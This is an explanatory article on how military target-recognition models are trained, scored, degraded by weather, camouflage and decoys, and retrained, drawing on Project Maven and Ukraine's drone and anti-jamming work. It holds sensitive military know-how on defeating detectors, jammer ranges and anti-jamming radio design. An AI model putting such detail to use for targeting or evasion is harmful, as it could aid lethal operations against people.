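# How often military perception and targeting models must be retrained, and whether that work still needs engineers

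## How a perception model is trained, and why it goes out of date

A perception model is a trained program that uses sensor data (images, heat, sonar, sound) to identify what is present and where. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in drone footage, to pick the engine noise of an approaching drone out of traffic and birdsong, and to hold a drone on course when jamming cuts its operator's radio link. Automatic target recognition, the military name for software that detects, classifies and tracks possible targets, is an older idea than the present wave of AI. Engineers used to write down what a tank looks like, but now they supply pictures of tanks and a training program works out the features. The resulting model performs well on things that resemble its examples and often badly on the rest, so it needs new training when conditions in the war no longer match those examples.

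### What a detector takes in and puts out

The usual perception model for images is a detector, which draws a box around each object and names its class. It takes in a grid of pixels, each recorded as a few numbers for colour or, from a thermal camera, for heat, and outputs a list of boxes. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes how the first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of fast detectors, produced that list in 2016. The program divided the image into 7 by 7 cells and calculated 30 numbers for each cell. Ten of the numbers described two candidate boxes, giving the two coordinates of each box's centre, its width, its height and a confidence score. The other 20 gave the probability of each of the 20 classes in the training set. The program then deleted any box that overlapped heavily with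 one with a higher confidence score, so that it did not report the same object several times.

Training sets the millions of adjustable values inside the model that determine those output numbers. Someone first labels each example image with the correct answer, which here is a box and a class. The model makes its guesses, a formula adds up the errors in position, size, confidence and class, and the computer adjusts every internal value slightly to reduce the total. It repeats this process, often hundreds of times over the whole collection. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the algorithm works out for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. Because engineers don't choose these features, a detector of Russian trucks may rely on forest-green paint or a painted letter Z as much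 as on the shape of a truck.

Most developers start with a model that has already been trained on other images. The first YOLO's developers trained most of its layers on a large general collection of photographs, added four new layers, and then trained the whole model on a smaller set of images with boxes. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples is called fine-tuning, and the set can be very small. Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO fine-tuned a detector for 15 types of military vehicle with 24 training images of each type (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026).

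A group of European institutes and arms companies tested how well freely available detectors work without further training on military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of these detectors on 3,316 frames of soldiers and vehicles from test sites in France and Norway. The frames had never been public, so no developer could have trained on them. The best model scored 29 out of 100, even though it only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle". Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the score of one of the stronger models from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground views. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on images from the military setting itself is still crucial.

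### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose some test footage contains 100 vehicles. A detector draws boxes on 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms by drawing boxes on bushes, sheds and shadows. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is also 80 per cent, because 80 of its 100 boxes are on vehicles. The two figures match only because the number of missed vehicles equals the number of false alarms. If the same drone flies over ten times as much empty field, the false alarms may rise to 200 while the detector still finds 80 vehicles. Recall would then stay at 80 per cent, but precision would fall to 29 per cent.

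An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the confidence below which the program discards a box. The detector might then find 60 vehicles and give 5 false alarms (recall 60, precision 92). A lower setting might give 90 vehicles and 60 false alarms (recall 90, precision 60). To score the detector across all settings, testers plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision for that class. The standard score, mean average precision, is the mean over all classes on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector with an average precision of 70 for tanks and 50 for trucks has a mean average precision of 60.

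Testers count an object as found if the detector's box overlaps the labeller's box enough. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly require at least 0.5. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5. A stricter measure averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and on it the best model in the European test dropped from 29 to 16. Gun barrels caused some of the poor scores. The labellers had drawn their boxes around the whole tank, including the barrel, while detectors trained on civilian images boxed only the hull. If the overlap was too small, the tank counted as missed even though the detector had found it. Liezenga and colleagues themselves doubt that this matters to anyone in the field. It is worth looking at the images before concluding from a low score that a model is useless.

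### Three causes of decline

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives now and the data it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies these shifts by which probability distribution changes, where x is the image and y is its correct label. In a covariate shift, the images p(x) change, for instance in brightness or contrast. In a label shift, the mix of classes p(y) changes, for instance to fewer tanks and more trucks, but each class looks the same as before. In a concept shift, the images stay the same but their correct labels, p(y|x), change. Inflatable tanks that nobody could tell from real ones would cause this kind of shift.

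These definitions help an engineer diagnose a fault, but for planning retraining it is more useful to ask what caused the change. Mud and camouflage paint can alter a picture in much the same way, and the definitions do not separate them.

Models often go out of date because their surroundings change. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), funded by the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues trained a detector on simulated aerial images in clear weather. On new clear images, it found 62 per cent of the objects (its recall), and 75 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). On the hardest of three test sets with mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves, recall was 14 per cent and precision 16 per cent. Models trained on one kind of bad weather did better on that set, but none found more than about a quarter of the objects. A filter that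 deleted doubtful detections raised the clear-weather model's precision to 54 per cent but could not recover the objects it had missed. Simulated weather is cruder than real weather, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. In real conditions, models can go out of date more slowly, but the effect is still measurable. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) compares detectors for a single street crossing and reports that those trained on images from 2023 did significantly better on 2023 test images than those trained on images from 2019 and 2020. The Pentagon's Project Maven also found that its models lost accuracy from one country to the next.

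A new camera, like new surroundings, changes the images a model receives. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, catalogued public collections of thermal drone footage and found that cameras adjust contrast frame by frame, sharpen edges, add false colour, or print the time and a crosshair into the picture. A detector can come to depend on any of these effects. In their tests, the choice of training data mattered more than the version or size of the detector, and even the best combination missed over 40 per cent of the drones.

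The objects a model must recognise also change. An army fields a new vehicle, crews weld on extra armour, or fire burns the paint off a hull. When a new type of drone appears, an acoustic model's training data contains no recordings of its engine. These changes can happen for reasons unrelated to the model. A crew that hangs a net over its tank to stop drones from hitting it would do so even if the drones had no software on board.

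The remaining cause is an opponent who tries to make the model fail. Opponents can use paint, decoys or netting, and Russian crews recently painted zebra stripes on their trucks. Such measures can work even when a person can still see the vehicle. In the camouflage images that Stein and colleagues collected, the vehicles were mostly in plain view, but their types were hard to tell apart once branches or nets covered the turret and tracks.

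Deliberate change differs from snow or new armour because the opponent reacts to the update. An update for snow will still work next winter. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that most methods for keeping models current assume that change is not malicious and that an update will fix it. An adversary's changes depend on the model in use, and once the model can handle them, the adversary looks for others. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes the resulting cycle in spam filtering and malware detection: the attacker studies the classifier and evades it, the designer retrains on the new samples, and the attacker begins again.

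The cycle continues in war, but more slowly than with spam, because a spammer can send a thousand test messages and see which get through, while an army learns about the other side's detector mainly from which of its trucks are destroyed. Designers can slow the cycle further by trying out likely disguises before the opponent does. They can also keep old images in the training set, so that the opponent gains nothing by going back to last year's paint. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attacks that copy the harmless class so exactly that no classifier can tell the two apart with the measurements it has. Retraining doesn't help then, and people must find new measurements, which for a perfect decoy would mean using another sensor or another angle.

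The countermeasure lifetime and the update lag determine how much of the time a fielded model can handle the opponent's current countermeasure. The countermeasure lifetime is how long the opponent uses one countermeasure before replacing it with another. The update lag is the time from the first appearance of a change to the day fielded devices run a model that handles it. If an opponent repaints every six weeks and an update takes two, the model handles the current paint for four weeks in every six. If an update takes eight weeks, then however good the engineers are, it arrives two weeks after the opponent has repainted again, and the model never handles the current paint.

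### The seven steps of retraining

Updating a model takes seven steps: noticing the failure, collecting examples, labeling them, training the model, shrinking it to fit a small onboard computer, testing it, and installing it. Much of the public information about who does this work in wartime comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes practice up to about the end of 2024.

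The person who notices a failure is usually a drone operator or an analyst, who sees a truck in the video with no box around it and decides whether this was bad luck or a pattern worth reporting. That decision is hard to automate because, without labels, software has no correct answers to compare the model's output with. One substitute is to average the model's own confidence scores and treat the result as its accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows for radar that such estimates tend to be too high under distribution shift, which is when they are needed. Another substitute is to monitor incoming images for departures from the training data, but this also raises alarms over harmless changes, and people then spend hours labelling images to find out that they were harmless. Speed also matters, so *Distribution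 Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measures both how often three such tools are right and how long they take to reach a decision. In civilian cloud services, engineers already set up alarms to start retraining automatically, an approach that *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) develops. On a battlefield, somebody still has to find out whether the alarm was caused by snow, a new lens or a new coat of paint.

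The units that fly and the companies that built the model collect the examples. This involves deciding which recordings to keep and when there are enough. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type. The American drone maker Skydio sent staff to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 to learn what it needed for its next model.

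Labelling needs the most people. Ukraine's defence ministry did not have enough labellers of its own, so volunteers and private firms drew the boxes, following written standards from the ministry's Avengers team. A labeller decides what an object is and where it ends, and without written standards people decide differently. Lenhard and colleagues found that some collections had boxes drawn tightly around a drone's body, while others included the arms and blurred propellers. A few boxes contained little or no drone. Software can do part of this work. Stein and colleagues had a general-purpose detector draw the boxes on their computer-edited pictures, which was a convenient case because they had already identified the vehicles in the original photographs.

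A machine-learning engineer then trains the model. Starting the run takes little work; Lenhard and colleagues left nearly all settings at the software's defaults and used a single graphics card. The engineer's main decision is which old images to mix with the new ones. A poor mixture can make the model worse on some kinds of images, as happened with the model that improved on images taken from the air but got worse on those taken from the ground.

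An engineer who knows the onboard chip has to shrink the model to fit it and decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. The smallest detector in the thermal tests needs 8.7 billion arithmetic operations per image and the largest needs 165 billion. At 30 images a second, that is about 260 billion operations a second for the smallest and 5 trillion for the largest. One Ukrainian firm sells its whole guidance module, including the camera, for $50 to $100, so the chip in it has to be cheap. Among the ready-made detectors in the European test, bigger ones did better. Ukrainian developers report that several small models, each for one kind of footage, are more accurate than one model that covers everything. Both findings can be true because a narrow task needs less capacity, but the Ukrainian approach leaves more models to keep up to date.

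The Avengers team tests each new version on a separate set of images that developers do not train on. For a given tank, the set includes images with other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. The tester decides whether the new version handles the new disguise without getting worse at the old ones. Somebody with authority over the weapon must also decide what performance is good enough, because test scores cannot determine that. Liezenga and colleagues call "reasonable performance" an open question that depends heavily on the context.

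Installing a new version is easy on some systems and slow on others. Zvook's team upgrades all its listening stations remotely. A drone with no network connection needs a technician to load the new version, and somebody has to decide which units get it first and whether the old version stays in use in the meantime. Moving the software to a different type of drone takes longer. Fitting the Ukrainian ZIR targeting kit to a new airframe requires manual adjustment, and CSIS says the whole process takes several weeks to a month.

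Only actual cases can show which of these seven steps can run without the person who does it today, and at what interval. A state that needs engineers to keep its armed systems working depends on their consent, because if they refuse, its models fall further behind with every change the other side makes. If software can do the same work quickly enough, their refusal does the state little harm, and one restraint on how it uses those systems is gone.

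## Project Maven: models that failed when the place or weather changed

Through Project Maven, the Pentagon has almost ten years of experience with models that stop working in new conditions. It launched the project in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted detection models to search the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, began with a small demonstration. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project.

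Most publicly available figures on how well Maven's models worked come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. The Pentagon classifies Maven's budget and has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson therefore relied heavily on several hundred interviews, and outsiders can check few of her figures against documents.

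### From Somalia to the Philippines

By the end of 2017 the team had models running on drone video in Somalia. As Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The models treated each video frame as a separate picture, so a detection could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Analysts found the flicker distracting and stopped using the software. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, the models also labelled clouds as flying school buses.

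Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on their shoulder. During a live raid, a model detected someone in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some sceptics began to change their minds. But Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were still wrong, a precision below 50 per cent.

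In Afghanistan the next year, the models labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. They improved, and their success rate there was 70 per cent, according to the review. In the Philippines the rate dropped to 30 per cent, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson gave the Philippine rate as 30 per cent "or lower" and said the objects were different too.

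Neither source defines success. If it means recall, the figures leave out false alarms. They also don't separate the loss caused by the jungle from the loss caused by unfamiliar objects, which may need different repairs. Models need more pictures of known objects to handle new backgrounds, and may also need new classes to handle new objects. The figures are good evidence that the models did much worse in the Philippines, but they don't reliably measure how well the models worked anywhere. Manson said Maven's own staff also struggled to decide whether a model was good enough, partly because nobody had measured how well human analysts did the same job.

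### Ukraine's snow and damaged tanks

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces. Maven's models failed to recognise tanks and missed objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. If labellers have marked every tank simply as "tank", a model cannot learn that difference from more pictures labelled the same way, and somebody has to go back and mark the wrecks.

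Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, Manson told The Wire China. The Americans gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the models. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, she described an effort to retrain the models "overnight", with calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud company asking for something better. She told The Wire China, however, that the scores started to come back up, "but that took time".

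Both can be true, because a training run may finish in a night while collecting and labelling the pictures for it takes much longer. According to Kraus, the corps had resolved its early technical difficulties by May and was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid "target". This suggests the repair took up to about three months. That estimate is rough, since some of the difficulties may have had nothing to do with the models, and the snow had melted by May anyway.

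In February 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison of Maven with human performance. According to York (2024) in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, repeats the 84 and 60 per cent figures but presents them as test results for objects in general, so it is unclear what the testers counted. The comparison may not be independent of Manson's other figures, because she wrote a magazine story about Maven for Bloomberg before her book. It is also more than two years old and describes an earlier stage of the project. But if the measurements were recent when published, snow still halved Maven's recognition rate two years after the team first met the problem.

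The review also reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, or 9,000 over an area 30 kilometres by 30 kilometres. The corps could use Maven despite this because people checked the detections before passing anything on. With Maven's help, the corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

### The 90-day cycle

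*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors kept improving Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir, a data company, built for the project. The platform shows the models' detections on a map together with other intelligence, and soldiers use it to choose targets, get approval and pass the order to a firing unit. The study draws on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one of the exercises.

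The work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release. The corps matched the cycle to its regular Scarlet Dragon exercises, which started with basic simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers attended the exercises and quickly saw what had failed. The contract set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the corps could change its requests as it learned.

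Soldiers using one model noticed that it performed worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could be better, so they kept working with the developers until it performed well in different conditions. An army that buys a finished product and hears from the supplier once a year has neither users who spot such a decline nor access to people who can fix it.

The 90-day cycle applied to the whole platform, including menus, data feeds and approval steps, so individual models may have changed more or less often. If new models had come only at the end of each cycle, a fault that soldiers reported on the first day would have lasted 90 days, and the average fault 45, even if the developers always finished in time. A snowy season lasts about as long as one cycle, so a fault reported at the first snowfall might not be fixed until around the thaw. That delay is tolerable for snow,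 because the fix will still be useful the next winter, but not for an opponent who repaints equipment every six weeks.

At least 21 software and AI companies took part in Project Maven, and some of Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, says there were more than fifty by the time of the book. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, used feedback from soldiers and programme staff to bring in developers, and it sometimes dropped some. The Pentagon could therefore replace a poor model by replacing its supplier. The arrangement was also risky because a model needs someone to maintain it. Google's models stayed in use after the company withdrew in 2019, until Apple bought the start-up that was maintaining them.

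### Ten thousand pictures for one model

Maven had trouble with its training data from the start. The Pentagon owned several years of drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems, so the team had to persuade one organisation after another to share new footage. Volunteers from the armed services labelled it first. Manson told The Wire China that they were inconsistent and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms replaced them, with mixed results.

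Training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review. At an assumed pace of one minute per image, that is 167 hours of work, or one long day for 20 people. Labelling therefore need not delay an urgent update for long if the images exist and trained labellers are available. Fine-tuning can need far fewer images, as Stein and colleagues showed with 24 per type of vehicle. Labelling becomes a burden when there are many models. In 2021 and 2022 the team narrowed more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Training even two dozen from scratch would take 240,000 images, or 4,000 hours of labelling at the same pace.

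In 2022 the Biden administration divided up responsibilities for Maven, and its vision models went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite images and maps into intelligence. In September 2024 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a labelling contract worth more than $700 million, probably spread over several years. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* compares this with an estimate that the whole world had spent $800 million on data labelling two years earlier. Whitworth called labelling the essence of machine learning for computer vision. But Manson said in 2026 that problems with labelling continue.

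The agency also went from one model to many. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes Whitworth as saying that after inheriting Maven he ended up with a lot of models, "because models can be tailored to different situations". If there is a separate model for snow, an analyst can switch to it at the first snowfall instead of waiting for a new version. But the analyst has no model to switch to for a country where nobody has collected pictures, or for a vehicle that has just appeared.

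### Twenty people at the screens

Using Maven Smart System, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Probasco says the Iraq cell is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

Those 20 people review the models' detections and choose targets. They depend on others to collect the footage, draw the boxes, train new versions and connect them to the platform. These others work for dozens of companies and several government offices, and there appears to be no public count of them. As a rough guide to scale, the $700 million labelling contract would pay for 1,400 people if it ran for five years and each labeller cost $100,000 a year with overheads (both figures are assumptions). That contract covers more than the work of one corps, so the 1,400 can't be compared directly with the 20. The fall from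 2,000 people to 20 is a saving in the command post, and it doesn't show that 20 people could keep Maven's models up to date.

### Watching Chinese ships in advance

In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them in advance of a possible war over Taiwan. The hard drives on the navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission, and the navy resisted before the team got the data. The team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, ports and infrared cameras. One defence official told Manson that the Americans were watching the Chinese military "all the time" to get training data.

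The team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. On small drone boats with a single camera, a splash of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Training on more pictures of destroyers won't fix that, though adding a second camera might.

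Installing the models on drones was another obstacle. In an interview with Bateman, the reporter Manson said that the models never arrived on time and that fitting them to many different drones was very difficult. She said some drone makers saw no need for Maven's models because they had their own, though as far as she could learn, those were trained on less data. The Pentagon may therefore hold the best collection of images of Chinese ships while some of its drones run models that were not trained on it. Collecting images before a war removes one cause of delay, but the resulting model may still not be on the right drone when the war starts.

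### The Iran war and what remains secret

In 2026 the United States used Maven Smart System in its war against Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. By early April the total had passed 12,000. Manson, who reported on Maven's role in the campaign, cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that such numbers are not necessarily the result of AI. The platform now also includes large language models, among them Claude, whose maker Anthropic is in dispute with the Pentagon over its use. The language models speed up other parts of targeting but do not find objects in the images.

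Target counts measure how fast the whole organisation works, but they do not measure the models' recall or false-alarm rate. A commander can strike many correctly chosen targets while the models miss many others. Iran may also have been an easier setting than Ukraine. Maven's early footage came from dry countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, and much of Iran looks more like them than like Ukraine in January. The war is good evidence that American forces rely on Maven, but it does not show whether Maven's models now work in unfamiliar places.

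On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, a formally approved programme listed in the Pentagon's budget. The Wire China reports a deadline of September 2026. Steady funding suits software that needs repeated retraining, because a one-off purchase covers only the model as delivered. Feinberg's memo also ordered that oversight of the platform move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days. Before the transfer, the NGA produced the vision models, and CSIS's account does not specify which office will produce them afterwards.

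There is no public figure for how often Maven's models are updated today. The 90-day cycle dates from 2023 and early 2024, and "overnight" describes an emergency in 2022. Whitworth said in 2024 that people were teaching the models "on a regular basis", which could mean weekly or yearly. It is also unclear how much of the retraining work Maven has automated. Analysts already confirm or correct the models' labels on the platform, and the Pentagon could use those decisions as new training data with little extra work. But one officer described to Manson how rapidly he agreed with the models: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If his decisions were used for training, any wrong detection he accepted would be treated as a correct answer.

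## Jamming in Ukraine: countermeasures answered by radio and hardware

In July 2024 Tõnis Voitka, co-founder of the Estonian drone maker KrattWorks, told Defense One (2024) that the product development cycle in Ukraine could be as fast as 24 hours. He attributed the speed to changes in Russian electronic warfare and to Ukrainian units that were eager to give feedback. Much of electronic warfare is jamming, which attacks a drone's radio links. Engineers answer it mostly with new radios, new parts and ordinary programming, which leave the perception models unchanged. The 24-hour cycle therefore does not show that Ukraine's suppliers retrain their models ninety times as fast as Maven's developers, who had recently been working in 90-day cycles.

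### What jamming breaks

A small drone usually depends on three radio links. One carries the operator's commands to the drone, another carries video back, and the third carries signals from GPS or similar satellites, which the drone uses to work out its position. A jammer transmits powerful radio energy on the frequencies of one of these links so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. The control and satellite receivers are both on the drone, so a jammer near the target can block both. The video receiver is beside the operator, who may still see the video after losing control of the drone. Spoofing, a related technique, imitates the satellite signals to give the drone a false position.

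A jammer near a drone can overpower a distant operator because, over open ground, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 5 km from the drone, the jammer is 250 metres from it, and both transmit with equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's. A portable jammer can therefore protect a single vehicle. CSIS describes Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones with their own generators that disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also cut off Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

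### New frequencies, hopping and firmware

KrattWorks' Ghost Dragon, a small reconnaissance quadcopter, first reached Ukrainian units in 2022. *Meet the Startups Building the Future of Autonomous Drone Warfare* (Biggs, 2025), a trade-press article, says without giving a source that battlefield conditions made the early versions obsolete "in months". Product descriptions from different dates show roughly what the company changed. Makers rarely publish who did which work, but the change itself usually shows what kind of engineer it needed.

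iRed's *Krattworks Ghost Dragon*, an undated page from a British retailer, describes a drone that transmits on two frequencies at once, both outside the usual commercial drone bands. If a jammer blocks one, the other keeps working. This was probably the earlier radio, because by January 2024 KrattWorks was advertising a more elaborate one that hops over a wide range of frequencies, according to the company's own description in sUAS News' *Krattworks Ghost Dragon ISR* (2024).

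In a hopping radio, the transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second in a shared order. A jammer without that order has to cover every channel at once. With 50 channels, it can put only a fiftieth of its power on each, and in the example above its advantage at 250 metres falls from 400 times to 8. The drone still loses its link there, but the jammer protects a smaller area, because the distance at which its signal and the operator's are equally strong shrinks from 5 km to about 700 metres.

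A radio engineer chooses the bands and designs such a radio, a hardware maker builds it, and a programmer writes the code that switches channels. The American firm Skydio had to replace its entire X2 drone because it lacked such a radio. The X2 used fixed frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were Iraq and Afghanistan and jamming was rare. Russian jamming defeated the X2 in 2022, and Skydio responded with a new model, the X10D.

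If a drone's radio can already tune to other channels, a programmer can do more against jamming by changing the firmware, the software stored in the radio and flight controller. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes two Ukrainian adaptations of civilian firmware, MILELRS and MILBETA. They show the pilot in real time how badly a link is being jammed, switch channels automatically and can use several receivers. In theory, an opponent could predict the hopping order and send false commands, but according to the same account, Russian forces were much better at broadband noise than at deception. A simpler fix is the cruise control in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction when the link fails, so that the drone flies out of the far side of the jammed zone. A few lines of conventional control code can do this without any training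 data.

KrattWorks gave the Ghost Dragon similar protection for its satellite link. By January 2024 the drone received satellite signals in two bands instead of one, and it had software to detect spoofing. These changes required a new receiver and more programming.

According to Electronics360, drone makers first added frequencies and then adopted systems that scan for clear bands, so jammers had to work with detectors that find a transmission's frequency and direction. Kvertus, a Ukrainian jammer manufacturer, has revised its anti-drone gun twice since 2017 and added products such as jamming backpacks. These changes are radio engineering and do not involve models that recognise tanks.

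### Relays and fibre-optic cable

A relay drone flies between the operator and the strike drone and retransmits the signals of both. This puts the transmitter closer to the receiver and lets the signal pass over hills. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reports that relays let Russia's cheap fixed-wing Molniya drones fly up to 50 km on average, when small piloted drones had usually managed 5 to 15 km. Radio engineers and hardware makers also developed these relays.

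Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the drone. The cable carries commands to the drone and video back as pulses of light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian forces have caused Ukraine serious trouble with these drones since mid-2024, although wire-guided weapons are decades old and ISW does not regard the cable as sophisticated technology. They could strike about 7 km deep with the drones in early spring 2025 and about 20 km deep by that summer.

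The cable's weight limits the payload, and the longer-range drones carry a warhead of only 1.5 to 3 kg, enough to stop a car. The cable sometimes catches on branches, but Russian crews also used fibre-optic drones in forests, where trees block radio signals and Ukrainian drivers had thought the roads were safe. Ukraine hung nets over its supply roads, which required neither radio nor software. By October 2025, ISW was reporting fibre-optic drones that served as relays for other drones, extending their range to as much as 60 km.

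No machine-learning engineer contributed to these radio and hardware changes, but they mattered more at the front than the AI of the time. Russian developers began making fibre-optic drones while they were still working on camera guidance. ISW judges in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that they probably did so to avoid waiting for camera guidance to mature.

### Finding the way by camera

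Jamming satellite navigation leaves a drone without its position, even if the operator can still steer it. A camera can supply the position instead. One method compares successive frames and adds up the movement between them, but small errors accumulate. Another matches the ground below with stored satellite pictures, which works only if the pictures still resemble the ground.

In January 2024 KrattWorks listed flight modes for lost satellite signals as an optional extra on the Ghost Dragon. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Eurosatory report* (2024) later listed navigation without satellites among the drone's capabilities, and by June 2025, according to Biggs, a neural network was comparing landmarks to keep it on course. This countermeasure does need a machine-learning engineer to train the network, but programmers and hardware makers still do most of the other work. Brian Streem, whose company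 Vermeer makes a similar system for Ukrainian drones, told Euromaidan Press that matching the terrain is "one piece of 35 other things" that have to work, such as the flight controller and the pressure sensor.

A navigation network also needs less upkeep than a detector. Snow or shelling can change the ground, but an engineer can often load newer pictures without retraining the network. An army also can't repaint a whole district to mislead it. Skydio raised the maximum altitude for flight without GPS from 30 metres to 300 partly by improving conventional geometric methods, which need no training, though it also used a lot of its own data.

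RazomUA's *Lucky Strike-2.1* reports that camera navigation removes the Ukrainian drone's critical dependence on satellites, but that the drone still performs worse under jamming. KrattWorks still emphasised its radio when it exhibited the Ghost Dragon at the World Defense Show in 2026. dev.ua's *Estonian Krattworks showed reconnaissance drones and barrage ammunition* described the frequency-hopping radio as the drone's defence against jamming, and reported that the drone could fly in radio silence if satellite signals were available.

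One function of the Ghost Dragon does depend on recognising classes of object. In the version iRed sells, a drone flying in radio silence starts transmitting once it detects people, cars, tanks, tents or roadblocks. If Russian crews disguised their tanks well enough, the drone would not transmit when it flew over them, and no change to the radio would fix that.

### Following a patch of the image

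Terminal guidance is software on the drone that steers it over the last stretch to an object the operator has selected. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch to select it. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another controls the flight. If the pilot selects the truck before the drone enters the jammed area, the drone can still reach it when a jammer beside the truck cuts the radio link.

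The tracker needs very little prior information about trucks. It takes the selected patch of the image as its pattern, finds the most similar patch in the next frame, and repeats this many times a second. The pattern is only seconds old and shows the same object that the drone is approaching. A detector has to match the object to a class it learned from pictures taken months or years earlier, so it can fail on new paint or an unfamiliar vehicle. The tracker follows a striped truck as readily as a green one because the pilot has already identified it.

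That saves retraining, but trackers fail in other ways. The pattern may be too small, a vehicle may turn and look different, or something nearby may match the pattern more closely. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A better camera or tracking method can fix such faults for all kinds of target. Some retraining may still be needed, since The Fourth Law also uses a neural network to refine the outline of the target. Much more is needed when the software has to find the target itself, as Ukraine's ZIR kit does. CSIS reports that developers frequently retrain such recognition models on new combat data because of decoys and camouflage.

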